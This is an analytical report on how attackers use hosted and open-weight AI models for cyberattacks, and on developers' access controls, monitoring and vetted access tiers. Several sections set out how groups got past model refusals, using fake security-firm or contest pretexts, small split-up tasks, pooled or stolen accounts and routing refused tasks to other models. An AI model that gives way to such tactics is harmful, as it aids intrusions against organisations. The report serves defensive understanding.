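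In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described the effort some groups put into keeping this access. One China-linked group tried to use a script that automatically opens premium accounts, passes the text-message identity checks and immediately cancels the subscription. Another used software that combines many Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts into a single service, which spreads the cost and makes each ban less disruptive. Others buy stolen access, a trade that Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* also mentions. Anthropic also keeps finding new cases of misuse, and between December 2025 and August 2026 it disrupted misuse of Claude in seven areas, from fraud to conventional weapons development.

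These reports cannot show what share of criminals prefer hosted models, because the companies that published the reports see little of what people do on their own machines. Some attackers use both hosted and local models. In November 2026, Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* reported Google's discovery of exploit_agent, a system that finds and exploits software weaknesses without a human directing each step. According to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, the system connected to leading models as well as local ones. Neither outlet explains how it divided work between them. An attacker could use the local model for requests that a hosted one would refuse, much as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues described earlier.

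Criminal forums provide better evidence about beginners. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) found frequent advertisements for supposedly unrestricted "dark AI" services until late 2024, and many requests for free access to them. Since then, forum users have complained that ways around the safeguards of mainstream models are hard to find and usually stop working within days. The study concludes that these safeguards make it harder for novices to use AI for crime at scale. These users would have little reason to complain if free open-weight models met their needs. However, users reported that DeepSeek had weaker safeguards than American models, so some may have switched to it.

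The main reason to stay with a hosted model is probably that the best ones are still more capable than open-weight models. The gap is wider for someone using a home computer, because the strongest open-weight models are many times larger than those that fit a laptop or home graphics card. Models that fit such hardware, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, make up about 41% of those in 10a Labs' survey.

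Cost may favor either open-weight or hosted models, depending on how a criminal uses them. AISI found that open-weight models were much cheaper at their developers' advertised prices. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, but an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A criminal who pays by the request can therefore save money by switching from Claude. One who wants complete privacy has to buy or rent powerful hardware, which may cost more than occasional use of a hosted model. Free trials and pooled accounts further reduce the price of hosted models.

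Convenience matters too, because a hosted model needs no installation or maintenance and often comes with search and coding tools. The growth in applications after Ollama matured suggests that convenience affects even people who can program. Many fraudsters have less skill and patience, and they can already get a mainstream chatbot to write their emails.

### A lead of several months

Researchers usually express the difference in capability between open-weight and closed models as a lag. They take the score of the best open-weight model, find the first closed models to reach a similar score, and count the months between the releases. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months on its index of general capability, compared with its October 2025 estimate of three months. The May figure corresponds to eight points on the index, about the difference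 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

AISI measured hacking ability separately. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated break-in to a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated a similar lag using its own cyber index and the newer GLM-5.3.

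| Estimate | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, open-weight models from January–September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The last two rows use different tests, so they are not evidence that the lag grew between July and October. The difference in what the models can do can also grow while the lag stays constant, if closed models are improving faster. AISI saw some of the largest jumps in models' hacking ability in its testing in April 2026, with the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warns that its July estimate cannot be used to predict when open-weight models will match them. People limited to home computers wait longer for the same capabilities. Epoch AI estimated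 in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models within a year.

### Using the time that access controls buy

If open-weight models catch up with hosted models in about five months, restricting access to a hosted model can keep a new capability from most criminals for roughly that long. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new hacking capability would cause 100 units of harm a month if anyone could use it, and that access controls prevent 80% of this until an open-weight model catches up. Over five months, the controls prevent 400 units. If defenders do nothing during those months, harm then rises to 100 units a month and the controls prevent nothing more. If defenders use the time to make the capability half as harmful, they prevent 50 units every month afterwards. After eight months, their work has prevented another 400 units, as much as the controls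 did.

For software, defenders have to find weaknesses with the best hosted models, fix them, and get the fixes onto people's machines. The last step can take the longest, and publishing a fix can help attackers by showing where the weakness was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. exploit_agent similarly compared the code of popular web applications before and after repairs. A head start of several months therefore helps much less when an organisation takes a year to install updates, and it helps almost not at all with old devices that nobody maintains.

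Zhuo and colleagues think that developers rely too much on access controls, which "fall apart once models become widely available". Even closed models can leak, or someone else can build an equivalent. They have in mind attackers who want money and are short of skilled labour. Such attackers can try thousands of targets cheaply and profit even if most attempts fail, so they do not need the best model. If an adequate model is freely available, restricting a better one does little to stop them.

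That argument is strongest for attacks that open-weight models can already carry out. It is weaker for new capabilities, because each new closed model starts with its own lead. Keeping attackers several months behind reduces the damage they can do, even though each restriction eventually stops mattering. The continuing demand for pooled and stolen accounts suggests that many attackers find the free models inadequate. But the trade in these accounts also shows that attackers get around restrictions on hosted models long before an open-weight model catches up, so the actual delay for a capable group may be much shorter than five months.

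Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build AI agents that can attack, use them to learn how real attacks would work, and then use the results to build agents that can only defend. They would confine the attacking agents to simulated networks with outside auditing. This confinement is an access control, and the plan works only if it holds until defenders have used what they learn. AISI likewise treats the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how long restrictions last.

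## Cyberattacks carried out with Claude

To use a hosted model for hacking, attackers have to get past its refusals and keep their accounts open long enough to finish the attack. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group that had done both with Claude. The company calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

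The group had built a scaffold that let Claude do most of the work by itself. Anthropic has since argued that scaffolds increasingly distinguish the most dangerous attackers from the rest. If that is right, tooling is a major cause of this kind of misuse. But Anthropic could not take this tooling away, because the attackers build much of it themselves.

### How GTG-1002 used Claude

Claude Code is a programming tool that lets Claude run commands on a computer as well as suggest them. The attackers connected it to ordinary, mostly open-source penetration-testing tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, which security firms use to look for weaknesses in systems with the owner's permission. The attackers' own code kept track of each break-in and passed results from one stage to the next.

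The stages were roughly as follows:

1. A person entered the target.
2. Claude divided the work into small technical tasks and assigned them to other instances of itself.
3. Those instances mapped the target's systems and looked for weaknesses to exploit.
4. A person reviewed the findings and approved the break-in.
5. Claude collected passwords and used them to reach other machines in the same network.
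6. Claude sorted the data it found by value, and a person decided what to take.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of this work. In its shorter summary of the campaign, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six important decisions per break-in. In one example from the full report, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. The person's share of the time was therefore about 1% to 14%.

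Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave another estimate in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He thought the campaign would have taken about ten people without Claude. If Claude did 80–90% of the work, the remainder would be enough for one or two people. The estimates agree, but both come from Anthropic, and neither seems to include building the scaffold. People had to do that before Claude could attack anyone, and Klein called it the hardest part of the whole system.

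### Why single requests looked legitimate

Claude usually refuses openly malicious requests. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, describes asking Claude Code to write a hacking program, which it refused to do. The members of GTG-1002 avoided refusals by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences.

A security firm testing a client's network makes many of the same requests as someone breaking into it. The owner's permission makes the test legal, but a model cannot confirm that permission from a request alone. Phishing emails raise the same problem of missing context. The attackers removed even more context by splitting the work into small tasks. Administrators routinely check whether a password works on a server, and the instance of Claude that did this had no information about the rest of the attack.

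Jones and colleagues studied attackers who split tasks between a capable model and a permissive one. GTG-1002 needed only one model, because it could split tasks between instances of that model. But the instance that divided up the work must have had more information than the others, so splitting probably does not explain why that instance complied, and the cover story is a more likely reason.

Anthropic could observe the whole pattern of activity, and it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At the attack's peak, the scaffold often sent several requests a second, faster than any human hacker could. (Anthropic first published "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day.) Monitoring therefore detected an attack that refusals had not stopped, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation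 and banned accounts as it identified them.

Anthropic does not say how many requests Claude refused, so it is hard to judge how much refusals slowed the group down. To avoid refusals, the attackers at least had to invent a cover story and hide the purpose of each task. That takes some skill, but a group can do it once and reuse the result for every target.

Claude's errors were a clearer obstacle. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check everything it claimed to have found. Murray suggests that this may explain why the group broke into so few of its targets. Good defenses could also explain it. The errors came from limits in the model's ability, not from its safety training, so attackers can expect fewer of them as models improve.

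Similar cover stories worked on Google's Gemini. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* describes a China-linked attacker who claimed to be competing in a capture-the-flag contest, a legal hacking competition. After the claim worked once, the attacker began later requests with it. An Iranian group posed as university students. While asking for help with a script, the group accidentally gave Google its encryption keys and the addresses of its control servers, which helped Google disrupt the campaign. Google would have received this information even if Gemini had refused the request.

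### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Outsiders cannot check much of the GTG-1002 story. Reports on break-ins usually include indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, so that other organisations can search for signs of the same attack. Anthropic published none for GTG-1002. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the omission and said the techniques were all off-the-shelf ones that defenders could already detect. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs but did not want to make them public. The company did publish indicators for several of the operations in its September 2026 report.

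Jen Easterly, a former director of the American government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had sped up and which standard tools could have done anyway. Scanners and password crackers automated parts of hacking long before language models. Klein's estimate of ten people is the closest thing to a measurement of how much AI helped, but it is a judgement.

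Other critics doubted that Claude would have cooperated. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refuses to believe that attackers can get models to do things "that nobody else can". This objection is less convincing because simple pretexts worked on Gemini. CyberScoop also mentions that researchers at New York University used a publicly available version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack.

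Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose owner was likely to catch them, and suggested that they wanted the publicity. That is possible, but many other groups have since used Claude for hacking, including criminals with no obvious interest in sending the US government a message. A simpler explanation is that Claude was good at the work and the risk of a ban did not deter the hackers.

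The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports a harsher accusation from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. He told an American senator that the senator was being manipulated by people who wanted "regulatory capture", or regulation shaped in their own favour. Anthropic has an interest in how governments regulate its competitors, and so did Meta. Neither company's motives show whether Anthropic's account of the attack is accurate, but Anthropic's are a good reason to want independent evidence.

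### The study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, June 2026) provides a larger body of evidence. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It leaves out other banned accounts that lacked enough detail to classify the activity.

They summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public database that sorts attackers' methods into tactics (aims, such as avoiding detection) and techniques (ways of achieving those aims). This gave 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

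Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together three parts:

- the threat posed by the person or group behind the account
- how much the model contributed to the harm they requested
- the harm that occurred or could have occurred

Many risk formulas, including the one for expected harm, multiply their terms. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that a zero in one part would not erase the others. If someone uses Claude to write working malware but has no known victim, multiplying would give a score of zero, whereas with addition Anthropic can still see that the account is concerning. The disadvantage is that the score measures how concerning an account is, not how likely its attacks are to succeed. An account with a score of 80 is not necessarily twice as harmful as one with 40.

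| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Accounts at medium risk or above, first six months | 33.5% |
| Accounts at medium risk or above, second six months | 56.1% |
| Median number of techniques, in both periods | 16 |
| Accounts that used Claude to develop malware | 560 (67%) |
| Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement | 54 (6.5%) |
| Average score, all accounts | 46.8 |
| Average score, accounts that used Claude for lateral movement | 56.4 |

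Lateral movement means going from one machine to others inside a network the attacker has already entered. Guru and colleagues found that it predicted a high score better than any other technique. Most accounts used Claude to prepare attacks, while the highest-scoring ones also used it inside the victim's network.

Technical skill only weakly predicted the other parts of the score. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. The correlation for the number of techniques was similar, at 0.27. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) adds that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. This fits the idea that Claude lets beginners do work that once required experts. But the most skilled attackers may also be the best at avoiding detection, and if they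 are missing from the data, skill would look less important than it is.

The rise from 33.5% to 56.1% is also hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The mix of techniques changed much less than the risk categories did. Searching for user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while development of malware and other attack tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. If many scores were just below the cut-off for medium risk, a small general increase could have moved many accounts across it.

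### Chat, programming interface or coding tool

Attackers can use Claude through its chat page, through a programming interface that connects it to their own software, or through Claude Code. Guru and colleagues compared accounts restricted to each of these and found statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. If tooling were a major cause of dangerous misuse, people who had to copy commands out of a chat window would probably score lower than people whose AI system could run them itself.

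This is not very strong evidence against the importance of the interface. Eighty per cent of the accounts had used Claude Code, leaving only about 166 for comparison, so the study could easily miss a moderate difference. The interface is also a poor indicator of the scaffold, because someone using the programming interface may have built an elaborate scaffold or none.

The comparison also cannot measure how many people each interface attracts to hacking. Klein told CyberScoop that in March 2025 attackers were copying and pasting from chatbot conversations, and that after Claude Code came out they used it to write scripts faster. If Claude Code doubled the number of attackers without changing their average score, the study would find no difference between interfaces even though misuse had doubled. The 80% figure does not settle this either, because it might match the share of ordinary programmers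 who use Claude Code.

### Testing the claim about scaffolds

Guru and colleagues nevertheless expect scaffolds to distinguish the most dangerous attackers from others in the future, and Anthropic calls scaffolding the "more durable differentiator". Their main evidence is GTG-1002, which had the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used a similar range, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. Since the number of techniques could not explain the score, they attribute it to the scaffold, which let Claude link the stages of an attack and make decisions as it went.

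The score has other possible explanations. Anthropic believed that GTG-1002 worked for a state, and the group had broken into government targets. Both would raise the threat and harm parts of the score even if the attackers had typed every command themselves. The group also used some of the techniques that were most common among high-scoring accounts, such as logging in to remote machines and packing up stolen data. Finally, the number of techniques predicted the score poorly across all accounts, so one large exception is not surprising.

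Testing the claim properly would require information about the scaffolds behind the other 831 accounts. ATT&CK has no category for an AI system that links the stages of an attack by itself, so the study could not count how many accounts used such a system or compare their scores with those of the other accounts.

Anthropic's role in designing the score creates another difficulty. If the people scoring an account treat independent action by Claude as a large contribution to the harm, scaffolded attacks will score highly partly by definition. Guru and colleagues checked for a similar problem with technical skill and found that removing skill from the score left the top six accounts in the same order. They do not report such a check for autonomy.

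The study also includes only attackers whom Anthropic caught. A scaffold that sends several requests a second is easier to notice than a careful person who asks a few questions a day, which would make scaffolds seem more typical of dangerous attackers than they are. But a scaffold that spreads its requests over many accounts could look like many minor offenders, which would have the opposite effect. Either bias could be larger.

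The better argument for the importance of scaffolds is that they remove manual work. Without one, a person has to read each answer, run the next command and paste the result back. With one, a few people can attack many organisations at once, even if each attack is no more sophisticated or likely to succeed.

A scaffold could make more attacks profitable by reducing the labour they require. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attempted break-in costs $1,000 in labour, succeeds 5% of the time and brings in $10,000 when it succeeds. The average return is $500, so the attempt is not worth making. If a scaffold cuts the labour cost to $200, the same attempt makes an average profit of $300. The number of attempts in the formula for expected harm then rises, even though the other terms stay the same.

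The scaffold still depends on a capable model. Anthropic attributes the GTG-1002 campaign to recent improvements in models' general ability and their ability to carry out long tasks, and to the tools connected to them. The same scaffold around a much weaker model would probably have produced more false discoveries and fewer break-ins.

### The operations Anthropic disrupted in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several later groups that had automated large parts of their work. The company chose the most notable cases, so they do not show what typical misuse looks like.

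GTG-20006 was a Russian-speaking espionage operation. Anthropic considers its identity consistent with public reporting that links it to Midnight Blizzard, a known hacking group. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in drone technology. AI agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware. When a product did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer recognised it. Defenders have traditionally learned to recognise attackers' tools, which forces attackers to spend time on new ones. This system could make that defence much less effective.

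Anthropic suspects that other break-ins came from affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. One suspected affiliate used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside. In another operation, AI agents did nearly all the work as suspected affiliates took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which let their holder into an account without a password. The tokens belonged to over 40 companies, and the thefts took about 34 hours. One break-in went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

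A Chinese-speaking group that included two university students automated the search for previously unknown flaws in network equipment. Its system examined the equipment's software, suggested possible flaws and tested attacks on laboratory copies. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. The system kept working while its owners were away, because saved notes gave each new session the results of earlier ones.

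Building a scaffold had been the hardest part for GTG-1002, but some later groups could download one. Anthropic says that public frameworks such as PentAGI, which coordinates AI agents for penetration testing, reproduce much of the same scaffolding. Several operations in the report ran on such frameworks or modified versions of them.

If anyone can download a good scaffold, scaffolds become a more important cause of misuse, but having one no longer identifies an unusually dangerous group. Anthropic had called scaffolding the more durable way to tell attackers apart, but three months later it wrote that the main difference between state-sponsored and criminal groups was now their intent.

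The same report contains evidence against ranking danger by autonomy. Anthropic calls autonomy and harm "separate axes" and notes that people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. Automation affected how many targets a group could attack and how quickly, but the damage also depended on other factors, including what the victims had to lose.

### Google's November 2026 report

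Google Threat Intelligence Group's report of 16 November 2026 gives another company's view, though Google also has a commercial interest. Its post announcing the findings, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), promotes its AI-based defence product.

Google's report found several groups using public frameworks in real break-ins. One framework, ARTEX, had already prompted an FBI warning that attackers had used it since at least August 2026 against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare and other sectors, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Another attacker used a customised version of PentAGI to scan organisations in Asia between late August and early October, according to Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*. Google's findings, which do not depend on Anthropic's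 data, therefore support Anthropic's claim that such frameworks are spreading.

The most automated case was exploit_agent, the system that looks for weaknesses by comparing web applications before and after a fix. Google found it on a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet. A note in one file described the system as a pilot, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google says this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting weaknesses without a person involved.

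The server also held data stolen from victims, but exploit_agent may not have stolen it. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google does not give the number of victims or establish that an attack written by the system led to the theft. A person could have stolen the data using other hacking scripts on the server. Google has good evidence that someone built a fully automated system, but much less evidence of how well it worked.

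Automation also produces many failed attacks. After two flaws in the programming language PHP were patched on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online that did not work, but defenders still had to check them. Other exploits do work. OKDIARIO's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* recounts Google's example of PaperCut, a program that manages printers. Researchers had working AI-made attacks on two of its flaws within a day, and four days later an attacker who had probably used AI launched them against hundreds of organisations.

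Google also counted a rise in the number of previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited, from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 22 in August 2026. This is weaker evidence about AI because the figures include attacks that people developed without it.

### What the attackers still needed

| Operation | Work that AI did | What the attackers still needed |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | 80–90% of the tactical work | A custom scaffold, choice of targets, approval of important steps |
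| GTG-20006 | Much of the phishing, malware development and data theft | Disposable servers, stolen logins, people who would fall for fake messages |
| ShinyHunters affiliates' token theft | Nearly all | A way into a software provider that served the other companies |
| exploit_agent | Finding the flaw, writing the attack and launching it | A server, access to models, websites without the latest repairs |

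Most of these needs are familiar. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told Hindustan Times that attackers still mostly target known, unfixed problems, but faster and at a larger scale. Anthropic likewise found that the operations in its September report relied mainly on stolen credentials, unpatched devices, exposed services and phishing. Exceptions included a lone activist who used Claude to exploit a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software.

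Refusals can still make a scaffold less useful, because it needs a model to do the work. But many of the individual tasks also have legitimate uses, and a system connected to several models, as exploit_agent was, can automatically send a refused task to another model. Public frameworks are hard to restrict because security firms use them to find weaknesses before criminals do and, as with open-weight models, nobody can recall downloaded copies.

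Automated attacks are noisy, which gives monitoring an advantage. Google found that current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave recognisable traces in network traffic and code. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, Sally Vincent of the security company Exabeam recommends looking for unfamiliar tools, unusual access to data and sudden changes in activity. These checks can work even when an attacker has a valid password, and they do not depend on recognising specific malware. But Google expects attackers to become stealthier, so this advantage may not last.

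Fixing the vulnerability is the defence that depends least on which model the attacker uses. A website that has installed the latest patch is safe from attacks on the old flaw, whether a person, Claude or a local model wrote them. Scaffolds don't change that, but they leave organisations less time to install the patch. In the PaperCut case, an organisation that updated its software once a month could easily have been too late.

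## Restricted and stolen access to cyber-capable models

The hackers in GTG-1002 got help from Claude by claiming to work for security firms. To help real security firms without helping such hackers, a developer has to know who is asking. During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI set up programmes to vet customers before giving them the full hacking ability of the strongest models. Everyone else gets a version that refuses most hacking tasks.

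A refusal that applies to everyone blocks defenders as well as criminals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 950 defenders and 50 criminals ask for a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Refusing all 1,000 requests stops everyone in both groups. If the developer checks applicants and admits 700 defenders and two criminals, it stops 96% of the criminals but only 26% of the defenders. The first half of Anderljung and Hazell's targetedness ratio, which divides the first percentage by the second, is then about 3.6, compared with 1 when everyone is refused.

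### Anthropic's tiers

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave organisations that secure critical software access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, puts the initial membership at about 50. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need safeguards that could stop attackers without blocking defenders, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built them. Guru and colleagues add that delaying the release let Anthropic study the model's offensive abilities before attackers could use them.

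In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously offered vetted customers a single level of access to weaker models. The new version has three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives these terms as of early December:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations, and individuals on paid plans | Organisations with professional testing teams | Organisations authorised to test critical systems, such as power grids |
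| Work it opens up | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a flaw is real | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, the most dangerous techniques |
| What applicants must show | Identity or business registration, a description of their work, basic account security | Also proof of testing experience, background checks and company-controlled devices | Also why Red Team Access is not enough, in a review involving the US government |
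| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

The public models have "conservative cyber safeguards that block most cyber work", according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). People can still use them to review code, patch known problems and find flaws in their own software. Some activities are off limits in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data.

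The access tiers differ mostly in the classifiers around the model. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), an entry in a software directory, reports that Anthropic describes Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model. Only Fable has safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. The difference between what the public gets and what vetted testers get therefore comes from deployment infrastructure.

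### OpenAI's tiers and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced its own pilot in February 2026, in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, and admitted users more widely than Anthropic did. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that only about 40 organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was trying to make its tools broadly available to defenders. OpenAI's programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red.

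The largest test of this system was GPT-6 Astra. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model, a level above the one it had assigned to earlier models. It launched Astra on 3 September to Daybreak customers, with ordinary subscribers to follow, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the broadly released version as one for defensive tasks. By the end of November, OpenAI offered the following:

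| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Any customer | Approved individuals and organisations | Approved organisations |
| Intended work | Secure code review, patching, planning defences | Malware analysis, incident response, sorting reported flaws | Authorised break-in tests and vulnerability research |
| GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary safeguards | Ordinary safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
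| Specialised cyber models | None | None | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps its ordinary safeguards for everyone without Red approval. Organisations applying to Daybreak describe their security work and may have to provide evidence of their identity. OpenAI requires individuals to be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key, a small device that proves the account holder is present at sign-in.

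OpenAI's approach depends more on dispositions than Anthropic's, because its top tier includes models that it trained differently. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* shows how several models responded to a request for a tool to decrypt a browser's stored cookies. GPT-5.6 Cyber provided the tool to a user with Red access. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol refused, with or without Blue access, and GPT-5.5 Cyber refused despite the user's Red access. This is a single example chosen by the company, but it shows that a verified tier may fail to help defenders if the developer changes only who has access.

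OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* (November 2026) describes the newest of these models as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training should reduce the risk of the model attacking other systems by itself, but it does little against a person who lies about which systems he has permission to test. Anthropic asks in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but this check still relies on the team's honesty.

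### A test of the tiers

Anthropic tested its tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten tasks that required planning and carrying out a cyber operation in several stages. The model had five attempts at each task under each set of safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the results:

| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
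|---|---|---|
| Public | 50 | 0 |
| Defense | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team | 0 | 34 |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards. This is almost identical to the Red Team result of 68%, so the remaining restrictions did not hinder the model on these tasks.

Few comparisons isolate the effect of deployment infrastructure this well, because the model and the tasks stayed the same while the safeguards changed. The difference between 0 and 34 completed attempts is far too large to be chance. But the safeguards blocked every attempt on the public version at the first prompt, which suggests that the tasks were easy to recognise as offensive. Real attackers hide their purpose or divide the work, as GTG-1002 did. The test didn't measure how often the safeguards would catch them, or how much harmless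 security work the public version blocks.

### No cyber misuse found on Fable or Mythos

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes cyber operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. Because the report describes selected cases, it is weaker evidence about all accounts on those two models.

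Limited access probably explains most of the result for Mythos. Even after Glasswing grew to roughly 200 partners, its approved users would have included hardly any criminals. But limited access cannot explain the result for Fable, which Anthropic released to the public.

Classifiers are a plausible explanation for Fable. If they usually stop a hacker at the first prompt, he has little reason to continue and leaves little activity to investigate. He can then move to Opus or Sonnet, which the attackers in the report were already using. Displacing attackers to these less capable models could still reduce harm, but the number of attacks might hardly change.

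Attackers also had little time to adopt Fable. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and within days the US government blocked foreign users from both. Anthropic could not immediately verify who its users were, so it withdrew both models entirely, as Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reported. Fable was available for at most the last three of the nine months that the cases cover. If attackers would otherwise have chosen Fable for one operation in ten, and Anthropic had examined ten independent operations, there would still have been a 35% chance that none of them used it.

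Price seems a weaker explanation. TrustList reports that the November version of Fable costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The cost adds up for someone scanning the whole internet, but it is small compared with the $1.5 million to $2.5 million that one group in Anthropic's report sought for data from a single break-in. Many of the attackers also used stolen accounts, which left the owners with the bill.

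Finally, some misuse may have gone undetected. Anthropic requires most members of its verification programme to let it retain their data to monitor for misuse. Some organisations are exempt from this requirement for Fable or Mythos, which presumably makes their accounts harder to investigate. A thief's activity on an approved customer's account may also look like the customer's own.

The finding is therefore reasonable evidence that vetting kept hackers away from Mythos, but weak evidence about Fable's classifiers. A count of blocked attempts on Fable would make it much easier to judge the classifiers. The same report mentions one case of illicit distillation, or training another model on a model's answers without permission, that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. Someone Anthropic did not want as a user had therefore obtained useful output from at least one of them. This does not mean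 that anyone broke into the restricted programme, because Fable is public.

### Stolen keys and false accounts

An identity check when an account is opened doesn't prevent someone else from using it later. In early 2025, Microsoft publicly accused a network called Storm-2139 of reselling stolen access to its AI service. According to Microsoft, the network collected customers' exposed login details, got into their accounts, altered what the service would do, and then sold the access with instructions for making harmful content, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent. A court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the network relied on, and the company later named four alleged members in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The case mainly concerned images, but stolen access to a cyber-capable model could be sold in the same way.

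Software usually connects to a hosted model with an API key, a long password that identifies the customer. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole such keys during their break-ins. Anthropic reports that they used one for about three weeks, including to attack a French retail chain and probe another company. A political activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Thieves can sell the keys or use them at the victim's expense, and the host attributes their activity to the legitimate owner. In the cases Anthropic describes, the keys came from customers' systems, and the attackers never broke into Anthropic's own.

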